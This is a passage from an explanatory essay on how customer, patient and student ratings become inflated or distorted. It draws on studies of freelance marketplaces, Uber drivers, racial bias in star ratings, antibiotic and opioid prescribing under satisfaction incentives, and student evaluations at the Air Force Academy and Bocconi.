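A policy change helped show whether clients inflated ratings out of guilt or fear of retaliation. After the ten months, the marketplace began showing future clients each freelancer's average private score. It released the scores in batches, so a freelancer usually couldn't tell which client had given which score. Clients who feared retaliation therefore had little reason to change their answers, but clients who didn't want to hurt a freelancer's prospects now had a reason to be generous in private too. Private scores started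 rising immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. This favours guilt over fear, though some clients may not have trusted the batches to protect them. Habit may also contribute. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of another platform, found that reviewers were less likely to inflate their ratings before they had absorbed its customs.

Guilt alone would explain why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues explain the rise by arguing that how much a rating harms someone depends on what everyone else gets. When the average is 3.7, a four is a good rating. Once most people get fives, a four makes the freelancer lose work, so a considerate client gives a five, which makes the next four even more harmful. They suggest that ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out because those settings are less personal.

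A driver's or freelancer's rating can stop measuring satisfaction even if the worker does nothing to influence it, because the customer knows it can decide whether the worker keeps working. In the car dealerships, by contrast, staff influenced the scores by begging for high ones or hiding unhappy customers.

### What a near-perfect average hides

Some invented numbers show how much information ratings lose when clients inflate them. Suppose half of all freelancers are good and satisfy 90 percent of their clients, while the other half are average and satisfy 70 percent. Each has done 20 jobs. Candid clients give five stars if satisfied and three if not. With inflation, three-quarters of the dissatisfied clients also give five stars.

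| | Candid ratings | Inflated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rating of a good freelancer | 4.80 | 4.95 |
| Expected rating of an average freelancer | 4.40 | 4.85 |
| Chance that a good freelancer has a higher average than an average one | 93% | 63% |
| Chance that a freelancer with 20 five-star ratings is good | 99% | 74% |
| Chance that a freelancer with 19 five-star ratings and one three is good | 98% | 48% |

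A client choosing between an above-average freelancer and an average one will usually choose well by picking the one with the higher rating, if ratings are candid. If ratings are inflated, the two freelancers have the same rating about a quarter of the time, and the average one has the higher rating about an eighth of the time. Clients would need about 100 inflated ratings of each freelancer to choose as reliably as they could with 20 candid ones.

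The last two rows show why one low rating does so much damage. When dissatisfied clients regularly give threes, even good freelancers collect a few, so the next client learns almost nothing from a single three. But if most dissatisfied clients hide their feelings, a three suggests that others also kept quiet. After seeing one, a client who was fairly confident that the freelancer was good thinks he is just as likely to be average.

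Rating inflation matters more on Upwork, where clients compare freelancers, than on Uber, which assigns the driver. Uber mainly needs ratings to find drivers who are much worse than the rest. It can set its minimum close to five stars to allow for inflation, but passengers then have to know that four stars is a bad rating.

Platforms have tried to get more candid ratings, with limited success. Airbnb started revealing hosts' and guests' reviews simultaneously, which reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.2 percent, according to earlier research cited by Filippas and colleagues. Better wording of the rating options has done more. In a randomised trial on an online labour market, reported in Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari's *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), labels such as "the best I have ever hired" significantly reduced inflated ratings. A kind client can easily give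 mediocre work a fifth star, but may hesitate to make a false claim that specific. Garg and Johari warn, however, that many initially effective ideas may do little in the long run, because people's rating habits change.

### What workers do to protect their scores

Another response to inflation is to hide how the score works. Hatim Rahman, a management scholar at Northwestern University, studied a freelance platform that had done this. Its earlier, transparent scores had failed to separate freelancers from one another, according to Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*. A hidden formula is harder to game, but it also makes it harder for honest freelancers to learn how to improve. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) found that some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others used the platform less. Their responses depended on how successful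 they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had already dropped. Many worried that their score would fall for no reason they could identify.

Upwork's private question to clients creates some of the same uncertainty. According to Upwork's *What factors affect my Job Success Score?*, poor private feedback lowers a freelancer's score even when the client's public feedback is good.

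A freelancer who already has a high score has reason to take fewer jobs, because a client he turns down can't give him a bad rating. A stranger with a vague brief or an unrealistic deadline is a poor risk for him even if the pay is good. Such clients may have to settle for freelancers with weaker records, or find nobody. Their dissatisfaction doesn't show in the ratings of the freelancers who declined them.

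Drivers have less freedom to choose their customers. When Rosenblat and Stark did their research in 2014 and 2015, Uber drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request without seeing the destination, and had to accept perhaps 80 or 90 percent of requests. They also risked deactivation if they cancelled unprofitable trips, so they concentrated on pleasing whoever got in.

Many drivers offered passengers bottled water and phone chargers at their own expense. Some ended trips early to lower the fare, hoping for a better rating. Others resorted to a form of survey begging, putting up signs that accurately explained that a four was a failing grade. Drivers also used eye contact and small talk to judge whether a passenger wanted to chat. Rosenblat and Stark call this emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for suppressing one's own feelings to seem welcoming, whatever the customer's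 mood. In their view, drivers did this work for ratings instead of tips, which Uber strongly discouraged at the time.

The same pressure gives drivers a reason to put up with rude or abusive passengers. A driver who objects risks a low rating and a complaint, and drivers felt that Uber tended to believe the customer. One driver near Austin, Texas, told the researchers that a very drunk passenger had accused him of taking an inefficient route. He said Uber cut his pay for the trip by about half. He got the money back by sending dashcam footage that showed the passenger directing him turn by turn.

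Rosenblat and Stark drew on about 1,350 items from five online forums for drivers, along with seven interviews. They point out that people who post on such forums may have stronger opinions or worse problems than other drivers. The study shows what some drivers do and why, but not how many do it. Not all these efforts distort the service. Passengers may well value a charger or a quiet ride, and a driver who offers them for the sake of his rating still provides better service. The effort becomes wasteful when it burdens the driver more than it benefits the passenger. Some drivers stopped buying water and snacks after Uber cut fares, but worried that their ratings would fall behind those of drivers who kept buying them.

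### Racial bias and the change from stars to thumbs

A supervisor who treats workers differently because of their race is breaking the law in many countries, and an employer can investigate him. Bias may not be visible in the handful of ratings that each customer gives, but the combined ratings of thousands of customers can affect a worker's pay. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of an American restaurant chain that found evidence that customers may discriminate against workers by race and gender.

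*Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025) studied a platform that replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up or thumbs down. Customers had been giving non-White workers slightly lower ratings, which lowered their pay because workers with lower average ratings received a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. Under the five-star scale, non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar White workers earned, according to the Rotman School of Management at the University of Toronto.

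The platform made the change without announcing it, so it is unlikely that anyone adjusted in advance. This let the researchers compare the gap between White and non-White workers before and after the change. Afterward, they no longer found racial disparities in ratings or income. Another change at the platform around the same time could explain this result only if it affected White and non-White workers differently.

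The researchers therefore also ran online experiments, having published their plans in advance. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, their own summary, reports that participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings on the five-star scale. They argue that choosing between thumbs up and thumbs down makes customers focus on whether the work was good or bad, which leaves less room for subtle bias. Suppose 100 customers are content with a worker's work, but ten give him four stars instead of five because of his race, perhaps without realising it. His average drops to 4.9, which can matter when nearly all other workers are close to five. On the thumbs scale, those ten customers would probably give him a thumbs up.

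A thumbs up or down records less detail than five stars. Seb Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, reports that the researchers say the loss hardly matters, since 85 percent of customers were already giving five stars. That also means the other 15 percent of ratings carried all the information on the old scale. If a four-star rating sometimes reflected sloppy work, the new scale discards that information along with the bias. For a platform that sets pay by small differences in averages, losing some detail still seems reasonable. The change does least about open racism, because a customer hostile enough to give an undeserved one star can just as easily give a thumbs down.

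Under its policy of excluding ratings from biased riders, Uber can identify a passenger who regularly gives unusually low marks, but it would have trouble identifying the ten satisfied customers in the example, who each took off one star.

### The case for ratings

Strangers need a reason to trust each other before one gets into the other's car or pays the other to write software. Filippas and colleagues found that ratings become inflated, but they still describe the evidence that rating systems benefit online markets as overwhelming. Ratings help customers avoid bad sellers and discourage sellers from doing careless work once hired.

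Even very high ratings can be informative. The median eBay seller has 100 percent positive feedback, yet when Hui, Klein and Stahl calibrated a model of rating behaviour to eBay data in *Learning from Online Ratings* (2023), they found that after 25 transactions, ratings identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. Ratings sort people faster when those people differ more. In the earlier example, inflated ratings made it hard to tell good freelancers from average ones. But with the same inflation, a bad freelancer who satisfied only 30 percent of clients would have about a 2 percent chance of getting through 20 jobs without a low rating, compared with 60 percent for a good one.

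Horton said in INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), a press release about the study, that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". That seems too strong for a system meant mainly to keep out bad workers, though it fits one meant to rank good ones. Comments on the freelance marketplace also became warmer over the years, so part of the rise in its ratings probably reflected happier clients. The study can't show whether ratings caused this improvement, since the marketplace also changed in other ways.

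Platforms can also check some complaints against other evidence. A driver in Seattle told Rosenblat and Stark that she liked Uber's record of every route because it kept drivers from taking customers the long way round. When riders' complaints about unsafe driving trigger a deactivation review, Uber may now check the driver's phone sensor data, and it takes that data into account if it suggests safer driving than the complaints describe.

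## Patient satisfaction and what doctors prescribe

A platform can seldom tell whether a driver or freelancer deserved a low rating. Good treatment is easier to define for colds, coughs and sore throats, which are very common reasons to see a doctor. Viruses cause most of these illnesses, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Antibiotics can also cause severe diarrhoea, and unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant to them. Many patients hope for antibiotics anyway, so a doctor who gives better care by refusing to prescribe them may get a worse rating.

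### Antibiotics and stars

Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic (2018) studied 8,437 visits for respiratory infections at an American telemedicine company, where patients rated visits with up to five stars. The 85 doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66 percent of visits, another drug in 15 percent and nothing in 18 percent, according to NEJM Journal Watch. WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles* reports that 90 percent of patients who got an antibiotic gave five stars, compared with 86 percent of those who got another drug and 72 percent of those who got nothing. Satisfaction was more strongly linked to what the doctor prescribed than to any other feature of the patients or doctors. Rita Mangione-Smith, a paediatrician not involved in the study, said the doctors prescribed antibiotics about twice as often as the prevalence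 of bacterial infections would justify.

Some doctors prescribed antibiotics in 19 percent of these visits and others in 90 percent, as the infectious disease doctor Paul Sax noted in NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018). The correlation between a doctor's prescribing rate and average rating was 0.41, so prescribing accounts for about a sixth of the variation in ratings. To reach the top quarter for satisfaction, a doctor had to prescribe antibiotics at least half the time, and almost all doctors in the top tenth did so more than three-quarters of the time.

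These figures alone don't prove that the prescriptions caused the high ratings. Obliging doctors may both prescribe more and be better liked. Patients who got no prescription may also have been annoyed for other reasons, such as being told to see someone in person. But Sax describes an earlier study that compared immediate, delayed and no antibiotics. Patients who got them immediately were more likely to be very satisfied, although they recovered no better than the others.

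The study also can't show that doctors prescribed antibiotics for the sake of their ratings. They had a motive, since each visit counted toward a doctor's overall score, and Martinez thinks patients may distinguish between doctors with 4.7 and 4.9 stars. But doctors overprescribe antibiotics in most settings, and these doctors may have done so to save time, since prescribing an antibiotic is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need it. In a companion study, Martinez and colleagues found that prescribing one saved doctors about 20 seconds per visit, or three minutes a day, according to Advisory Board's *Give me antibiotics—or else* (2018).

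Doctors may also overestimate how many patients they would disappoint by withholding antibiotics. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of adults with coughs in several countries, found that 95 percent were satisfied with their visit. Going without antibiotics lowered satisfaction only among patients who had hoped for them. The odds of a prescription were 12 times higher when clinicians thought a patient wanted antibiotics, but patients who asked for them were no more likely to get them. Clinicians' guesses about which patients were satisfied matched the patients' own answers barely more often than chance.

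### Practices that prescribed less

*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers 68,607 visits by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold, for which antibiotics are never appropriate. The visits were at Included Health, a telemedicine company that trains its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics. New clinicians took an online course from Stanford's medical school that used role-play to show how to discuss antibiotics with patients. Patients rated 47,695 of the visits, and the table compares these with the visits that Martinez and colleagues studied.

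| What the patient got | Martinez and colleagues: share of visits | Gave five stars | Kambam and colleagues: share of rated visits | Gave five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 66% | 90% | 15% | 98% |
| Another drug | 15% | 86% | 62% | 96% |
| Nothing | 18% | 72% | 23% | 92% |

Included Health's clinicians prescribed far fewer antibiotics and still got five stars in 95 percent of rated visits, compared with 87 percent at the other company. A practice can do this partly because patients seem to mind leaving without any prescription much more than leaving without an antibiotic. Suppose the doctors in Martinez's study had prescribed like those at Included Health, and their patients had still given five stars in 90 percent of visits with an antibiotic, 86 percent with another drug and 72 percent with no prescription. Antibiotic use would have fallen by more than three-quarters, but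 the overall share of five-star ratings would have fallen only from 87 percent to about 83. Most patients would have received something else, such as a cough medicine or a nasal spray. These may not do much for a cold either, but they don't breed resistant bacteria.

At both companies, patients were still about three times as likely to give fewer than five stars after a visit without a prescription as after a visit with an antibiotic. At Included Health, 2.4 percent of patients who got no prescription gave one star, compared with 0.1 percent of those who got an antibiotic. If these rates held, a clinician who always prescribed an antibiotic would average 4.97 stars and one who never prescribed anything would average 4.83. Kambam and colleagues question whether such small differences are meaningful. They mean little as a measure of how patients feel, but could matter to a clinician whose employer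 ranks staff by rating.

The comparison also can't show how much the training achieved. Almost half the visits in Martinez's companion study were for sinusitis, according to I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018). Antibiotics are sometimes right for sinusitis, and Kambam and colleagues left it out. But even for the same diagnoses, Included Health's antibiotic rates were lower than published telemedicine rates, by almost 75 percent for upper respiratory infections and 50 percent for bronchitis. Some of this gap could come from clinicians who diagnosed sinusitis to justify an antibiotic, since those visits would not appear in the data. Included Health's visits also took place years later, when a broader range of people used telemedicine.

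A before-and-after comparison within one organisation avoids some of these problems. Stenehjem, Wallin and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of an Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative in a Large Urgent Care Network*, followed the urgent care clinics of Intermountain Health, a Utah-based hospital system. In July 2019 Intermountain began educating clinicians and patients, added prompts to its prescribing software and let clinicians see one another's prescribing rates. Managers separately made extra pay depend partly on prescribing antibiotics in fewer than half of respiratory visits. The share of these visits ending in an antibiotic prescription fell from 48 percent to 33 percent in the first year and 26 percent in the second. For conditions that never need antibiotics, it fell from 19 percent to 7.5 percent in the first year. The average satisfaction rating for respiratory visits fell from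 4.4 to 4.3 out of 5, based on a little over 2,000 surveys in each period.

Patients who got antibiotics were still happier, averaging 4.4 during the first year compared with 4.2 for the others. Before the programme, the two groups averaged 4.5 and 4.2. The clinics' average hardly moved because shifting about 15 patients in every 100 from the happier group to the less happy one would lower it by only 0.04. A single doctor who cut back sharply could still fall behind colleagues who did not, especially if her employer judged her by her rank. She would lose little ground if nearly all of them cut back together, as 95 percent of Intermountain's clinicians did.

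Doctors who are paid to prescribe less could try to game that target too. At Intermountain, relabelling a cold as sinusitis would not have helped, because the target covered all respiratory diagnoses. Diagnoses shifted the other way, with those that never justify an antibiotic rising from 42 to 50 percent of respiratory visits and those that sometimes do falling from 48 to 41 percent. Some doctors may previously have chosen a diagnosis to fit the prescription, although the start of the Covid pandemic could also have changed which patients came in. A doctor could also meet the target by withholding antibiotics from people who need them, but patients with conditions such as pneumonia still got them in 95 percent of visits. Emergency department visits in the following two weeks rose slightly overall, but not among patients whose conditions never need antibiotics.

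Time and communication can make up for some of the disappointment. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a study of children's telemedicine visits in which paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors but had 50 percent higher odds of a five-star rating. Longer visits improved the odds only when the doctor prescribed no antibiotic, with each additional six seconds raising them by 3 percent, which compounds to about a third for a full minute. Kambam and colleagues looked for the same pattern in adults but found that an extra minute helped slightly whatever the clinician prescribed.

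Martinez's team suggested leaving respiratory infections out of doctors' overall ratings. This would remove the incentive where it does the most harm, and a company would still learn from other visits whether a doctor was rude or inattentive. The approach works only because anyone can tell in advance which visits are the ones where patients tend to want the wrong treatment.

### The pain questions in American hospitals

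Pain relief is a harder case because no single number of opioid tablets is right after an operation, and only the patient knows how much it hurts. Too many tablets can lead to addiction, but untreated pain is also a failure of care. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards to correct the widespread undertreatment of pain. According to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, these standards were based partly on a mistaken understanding of how addictive opioids are. They helped establish pain as a "fifth vital sign" that nurses had to check along with pulse and temperature.

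Hospitals also had a financial reason to pay attention to pain. American hospitals survey a sample of adult patients soon after discharge using a standard questionnaire, HCAHPS (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems). Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, publishes the results. It also withholds a small percentage of its payments to hospitals and redistributes the money according to a performance score. The survey counted for 30 percent of that score in fiscal year 2014 (Hays, 2016), and its weight later fell to 25 percent.

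Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* gives the wording of the three pain questions. Patients first said whether they had needed medicine for pain. Those who had then said how often their pain was well controlled, and how often staff "did everything they could to help you with your pain". Medicare's scoring counted only the answer "always", so "usually" helped a hospital's score no more than "never". Even when a doctor had a good reason to refuse a stronger drug, the patient could feel that staff had not done everything they could.

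The amount of money at stake was small. In fiscal year 2016 Medicare withheld 1.75 percent of the relevant payments. Pain control could earn a hospital up to 10 of the survey's 100 points, and the survey made up a quarter of the performance score, so pain directly accounted for 2.5 percent of the score. For a hospital with $100 million in such payments, Medicare withheld $1.75 million, and 2.5 percent of that is about $44,000. The pain points were worth more than this, because Medicare paid out everything it withheld and few hospitals came near the maximum score. If the average performance score was 40 out of 100, moving from the worst possible pain score to the best would have brought in about $110,000, or about 0.1 percent of the hospital's payments. It could have brought in up to three times as much if pain was the hospital's weakest area, since that area determined 20 further survey points.

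Clinicians could nevertheless feel strong pressure. Hospital managers could attach their own bonuses or warnings to the scores, much as Porsche's local centres had created their own incentives for the net promoter score. Medicare also published the results, so they could affect a hospital's reputation as well as its income. The incentive did not necessarily favour opioids, however. *Economic analysis of implementing virtual reality therapy for pain among hospitalized patients* included possible changes in survey payments in its estimate of the value of virtual reality headsets for pain relief.

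Members of Congress and doctors' organisations, including the American College of Emergency Physicians, argued that the questions encouraged overprescribing (U.S. Pain Foundation). In July 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed to remove the answers from the payment formula but keep publishing them (American Hospital Association, 2016). It adopted the change that November. CMS said it wanted to "eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications" (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 2016). In the same announcement, it said there was no empirical evidence of such an effect.

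CMS then replaced the questions themselves. From 2018, the survey asked patients how often staff had talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. Staff could do well on these questions without prescribing anything, but a hospital could also get a high score while its patients remained in pain. Congress barred Medicare in 2018 from publishing the answers or using them to set payments, as HFMA's *Patient Experience* reports, and CMS removed the questions the following year. The U.S. Pain Foundation had opposed dropping the original questions because adequate pain control is among the main concerns of hospital patients and their families.

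### Testimony and evidence about opioids

Many clinicians believed that satisfaction scores led to more opioid prescribing. For *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* (2020), Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues interviewed 23 doctors and nurses at six hospitals in one Midwestern system. All but a few thought hospitals had contributed to the epidemic, and several blamed Medicare's payment policy. One nurse said that when a patient with a stomach disorder kept returning to the emergency room, staff gave in and supplied pain medicine for the sake of satisfaction scores.

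That example does not fit the payment policy well. HCAHPS covers people admitted to hospital, so patients treated in the emergency department and sent home do not receive it. Hospitals often run other satisfaction surveys, and the nurse may have had one of those in mind. Most of the interviews also took place after October 2017, when Medicare stopped counting pain answers toward payment. Clinicians may have been remembering earlier pressure, or their hospitals may have kept it up.

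Hospitals can lose money when patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and this may also have increased prescribing. In the interviews, one hospital doctor said that colleagues gave patients a 30-day supply of opioids so that anyone who ran out and came back would not count as a readmission. If this was common, removing the pain questions would have left another cause of overprescribing in place.

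To show that the payment policy increased prescribing, researchers would need to compare hospitals with more and less money at stake, or the same hospitals before and after the change. The second comparison would be difficult because so much else changed at the time. In 2016, for example, New York limited first prescriptions for acute pain to a seven-day supply. The best evidence that satisfaction pay affects treatment comes from a different kind of care. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for recent back pain, which rarely help. The link may partly reflect which practices choose satisfaction bonuses, but the research at least compares doctors with different incentives.

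Prescribing fewer opioids does not necessarily lower satisfaction. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) compared 88 patients who had keyhole hip surgery at one New York centre before a new prescribing limit with 25 who had it afterwards. The average prescription fell by 56.5 percent, from the equivalent of about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. Satisfaction with pain control was 4.78 out of 5 before the change and 4.76 afterwards, and patients did not ask for noticeably more refills.

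The study was designed to detect a difference of about a third of a point in satisfaction, and with only 25 patients in the second group, it could have missed a small drop. It also doesn't show how patients with chronic pain would respond to a reduced dose, and they may react very differently. But it suggests that surgeons had been giving many patients more tablets than they needed to be satisfied. Bloom and colleagues cite a survey in which about 30 percent of emergency doctors believed that prescribing opioids improved satisfaction scores. If those doctors were wrong about many of their patients, a satisfaction target could encourage overprescribing even though the extra drugs did not raise the score.

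### Higher satisfaction and higher mortality

The most alarming finding about patient satisfaction concerns deaths and comes from a study by Fenton and colleagues. They used a national survey that followed 51,946 adults, all of whom had recently visited a doctor, for two years each. In the first year, participants rated their overall care from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers divided them into four groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' care and spending in the second year, adjusting for age, income, insurance, chronic diseases, self-rated health and prior use of care.

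Compared with the least satisfied group, the most satisfied group spent 8.8 percent more on health care and 9.1 percent more on prescription drugs. They had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital stay and slightly lower odds of an emergency visit. The researchers could check death records for 36,428 participants over an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died. The most satisfied had a 26 percent higher risk of death than the least satisfied (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 53 percent).

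Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and sometimes cause harm. This is plausible, but the study did not measure which treatments patients had requested or whether they needed them. The effect also looks too large for this explanation. A 26 percent higher risk of death means roughly one additional death per hundred people over four years, while the difference in spending was about $400 per person per year. Unnecessary care would have to be extremely dangerous for that much spending to cause that many deaths.

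A different explanation is that people close to death may get more attention from their doctors and appreciate it. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule this out. The most satisfied participants reported better health on average. The association with mortality also grew stronger, to 44 percent, when the researchers excluded people with both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases. But researchers cannot distinguish a manageable cancer from a fatal one using broad questions about health and a count of common diseases. After adjustment, the most satisfied participants were also more likely to rate their health as either excellent or poor, so the group with better average health may have included some very sick people.

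Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalysed data from the same national survey. They separated deaths that good medical care can often prevent from deaths that it usually cannot. Better care experiences were associated with more deaths of the second kind, but had no significant association with preventable deaths. Of the five survey questions, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with the patient was significantly associated with mortality, which would fit with doctors spending more time with patients they cannot save. They also found that more than half of participants moved to a different satisfaction group within a year, so a single answer is a poor guide to how someone felt about their care over the following four years.

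The reanalysis weakens the case that pleasing patients increases their risk of death, but does not refute it. Splitting the deaths into two kinds leaves fewer of each to analyse, so the reanalysis could have missed a moderate effect on preventable deaths. Deaths caused by an unnecessary operation or drug might also fall outside the preventable category. Fenton's group later acknowledged, in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), that their original study had included few deaths and that critics thought it had adjusted too little for illness.

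Even a reliable association would be weak evidence about the effects of rewarding doctors for satisfaction, because the survey was for national statistics and nobody's pay depended on the answers. A doctor might have treated all their patients well, even if some very satisfied ones were dying and some dissatisfied ones were healthy.

### Comparing doctors instead of patients

Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, avoided this problem by asking whether primary care doctors whose patients received more unnecessary care got better ratings. They chose eight services that rarely help the patients in question, such as prostate cancer tests for men of 75 and over and scans for ordinary headaches. They used Medicare bills to estimate how much of this care the patients of each of 100,743 primary care professionals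 received. The ratings came from a separate sample of patients, with almost no overlap, so a patient who demanded many tests and was grateful for them could not create a link between unnecessary care and better ratings on his own.

Doctors whose patients received more unnecessary care did not get better ratings. The researchers divided the doctors into ten groups by how much of this care their patients received, and the groups' ratings differed by at most 0.06 points on a ten-point scale for every measure except waiting times. Patients of the doctors with the most unnecessary care rated waiting times about 0.45 points worse than patients of the doctors with the least.

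This result need not conflict with Martinez's findings. A patient who calls a telemedicine service with a cold usually wants one thing from a doctor they have never met, and rates the doctor minutes after getting or not getting it. In Sanghavi's data, patients looked back over six months with a doctor they often knew well. Few patients would think to request several of the eight services, such as an extra thyroid hormone test, so a doctor who skips them disappoints few of them. The study is good evidence that satisfying patients does not generally require wasteful care, but there may still be a trade-off for the treatments patients ask for.

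Other research gives reasons to keep listening to patients. A review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, concluded that better experiences go with closer adherence to recommended treatment, better clinical outcomes and safer hospital care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes Doyle and colleagues' review of 55 studies. In that review, 77 percent of the results counted linked better experiences to safer or more effective care, 22 percent showed no link, and less than 1 percent linked better experiences to worse care. A patient whose doctor listens may mention a symptom she otherwise would not have, or take a drug correctly because she understands what it is for.

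This research is observational, like Fenton's study. A hospital with enough nurses may have both happier and safer patients because somebody comes when they ring the bell. If so, survey scores would help patients choose a good hospital. But a bonus for raising those scores would make patients safer only if managers spent it on something like more nurses, and not on teaching the existing ones to ask patients to answer "always" on the survey.

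## Student ratings of teachers, compared with what students learned

Researchers can test ratings better at universities than in medicine, where they rarely know how a patient would have fared with a different doctor. A few universities assign students to teachers at random, give every class the same exam, and then require the students to take harder courses in related subjects. Researchers can therefore compare a teacher's ratings with how well her students did later.

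Students usually fill in a rating form in the last few weeks of a course, before they get their final grades. The form often asks them to agree or disagree, on a five-point scale, with statements about the course and the teacher. The university averages the answers and may compare each teacher's average with the department's. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) report in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that nearly all North American colleges and universities use these ratings to evaluate teaching, and that the results can affect hiring, dismissal, merit pay and promotion. Hardly anyone objects to teachers using the ratings to improve their own courses, but people disagree about using them in job decisions, which can be especially harsh for teachers on short contracts. At Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, ratings weigh heavily in whether contract teachers get further courses,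 according to the faculty union's notice *Important Arbitration Decision Validates What Many of Us Already Know* (WLUFA).

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students who attended the United States Air Force Academy, a university that trains officers, between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to teachers in required courses at random, except that it spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across classes. All teachers of a course follow the same syllabus and give the same exams at the same time. Even humanities students have to take a second calculus course and several engineering courses that build on the first calculus course, so they can't escape the effects of a bad calculus teacher by avoiding mathematics.

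The main analysis covers introductory calculus, where teachers had almost no way to favour their own students. They set no quizzes or assignments of their own, and they marked the exams together, with one teacher grading the first question for every student and another grading the second.

Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse than expected each calculus teacher's students did in her own course and in later required courses, then compared both estimates with her ratings. Students of highly rated teachers tended to do better in calculus and worse in the later courses. A teacher's rank in the ratings correlated at 0.36 with her rank in calculus results and at −0.31 with her rank in later results. The same pattern appeared for all six rating questions they report, including how much students thought they had learned, though three of the six negative relationships were only marginally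 significant. The teacher whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh in calculus results.

These effects are small. A teacher whose effect on students' later marks was one standard deviation above average raised those marks by a little under half a percentage point. By the same estimates, an extra point on a teacher's average rating went with later marks lower by at most a fifth of a percentage point. A student with a popular teacher therefore lost very little. The finding matters more to a university that promotes people by their ratings, since it may be favouring slightly worse teachers.

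Carrell and West also conclude that teachers who do best at raising calculus marks harm their students' later performance. The evidence for this is weaker, because in their main model the estimated relation between teachers' effects on calculus marks and on later performance is negative but far from statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that a teacher's calculus results are a poor guide to how her students will do later.

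### Teaching for the exam

Calculus teachers at the academy got a copy of the exam in advance. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced teachers may have kept closely to the tested material, while experienced ones covered more material and gave students a deeper understanding. This would fit their finding that students of teachers with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than other students, but better in the courses that followed.

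It would also explain the ratings. A student who spends an hour on why a method works has an hour less to practise exam problems, and she can't know yet that the explanation will help her in aeronautics a year later. If she gives a low rating, she may be accurately reporting how well the teacher prepared her for the exam.

Carrell and West did not observe any lessons, and they offer other explanations. Students whose teachers coached them well may overestimate their ability and study less for the next course. Students with disappointing calculus grades may work harder afterwards to make up for them, in which case the weaker calculus teachers would get credit for their students' extra effort.

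The study also doesn't show that anyone taught to the exam to get good ratings. Most of the junior teachers were young officers with master's degrees, and a new teacher may stick to the syllabus because she is less sure of the material outside it. Like the telemedicine doctors who prescribed antibiotics, these teachers may have had several reasons for doing what raised their scores.

Paying teachers by exam results instead of ratings would not solve this problem, because coaching raises both. Carrell and West mention a proposal by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal to write entirely new questions for every exam, so that teachers gain nothing by drilling students on old ones. This would help at the academy only if teachers also stopped seeing the exam beforehand.

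### A second test in Milan

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, did a similar study at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed the students who entered in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to a new class for each compulsory course. All classes in a course covered the same material, and students on the same degree programme took the same exam. The researchers estimated how effective the teaching was in each of 230 classes from how its students did in later courses.

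Students of the most effective teachers later earned grades 23 percent of a standard deviation higher than students of the least effective, a difference of about 3 percent of the average grade. In the 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues estimated that this corresponded to a difference of about 14 euros a month in starting salary. As at the Air Force Academy, teachers got worse ratings if their students did better later, and better ratings if their students got high grades in the current course.

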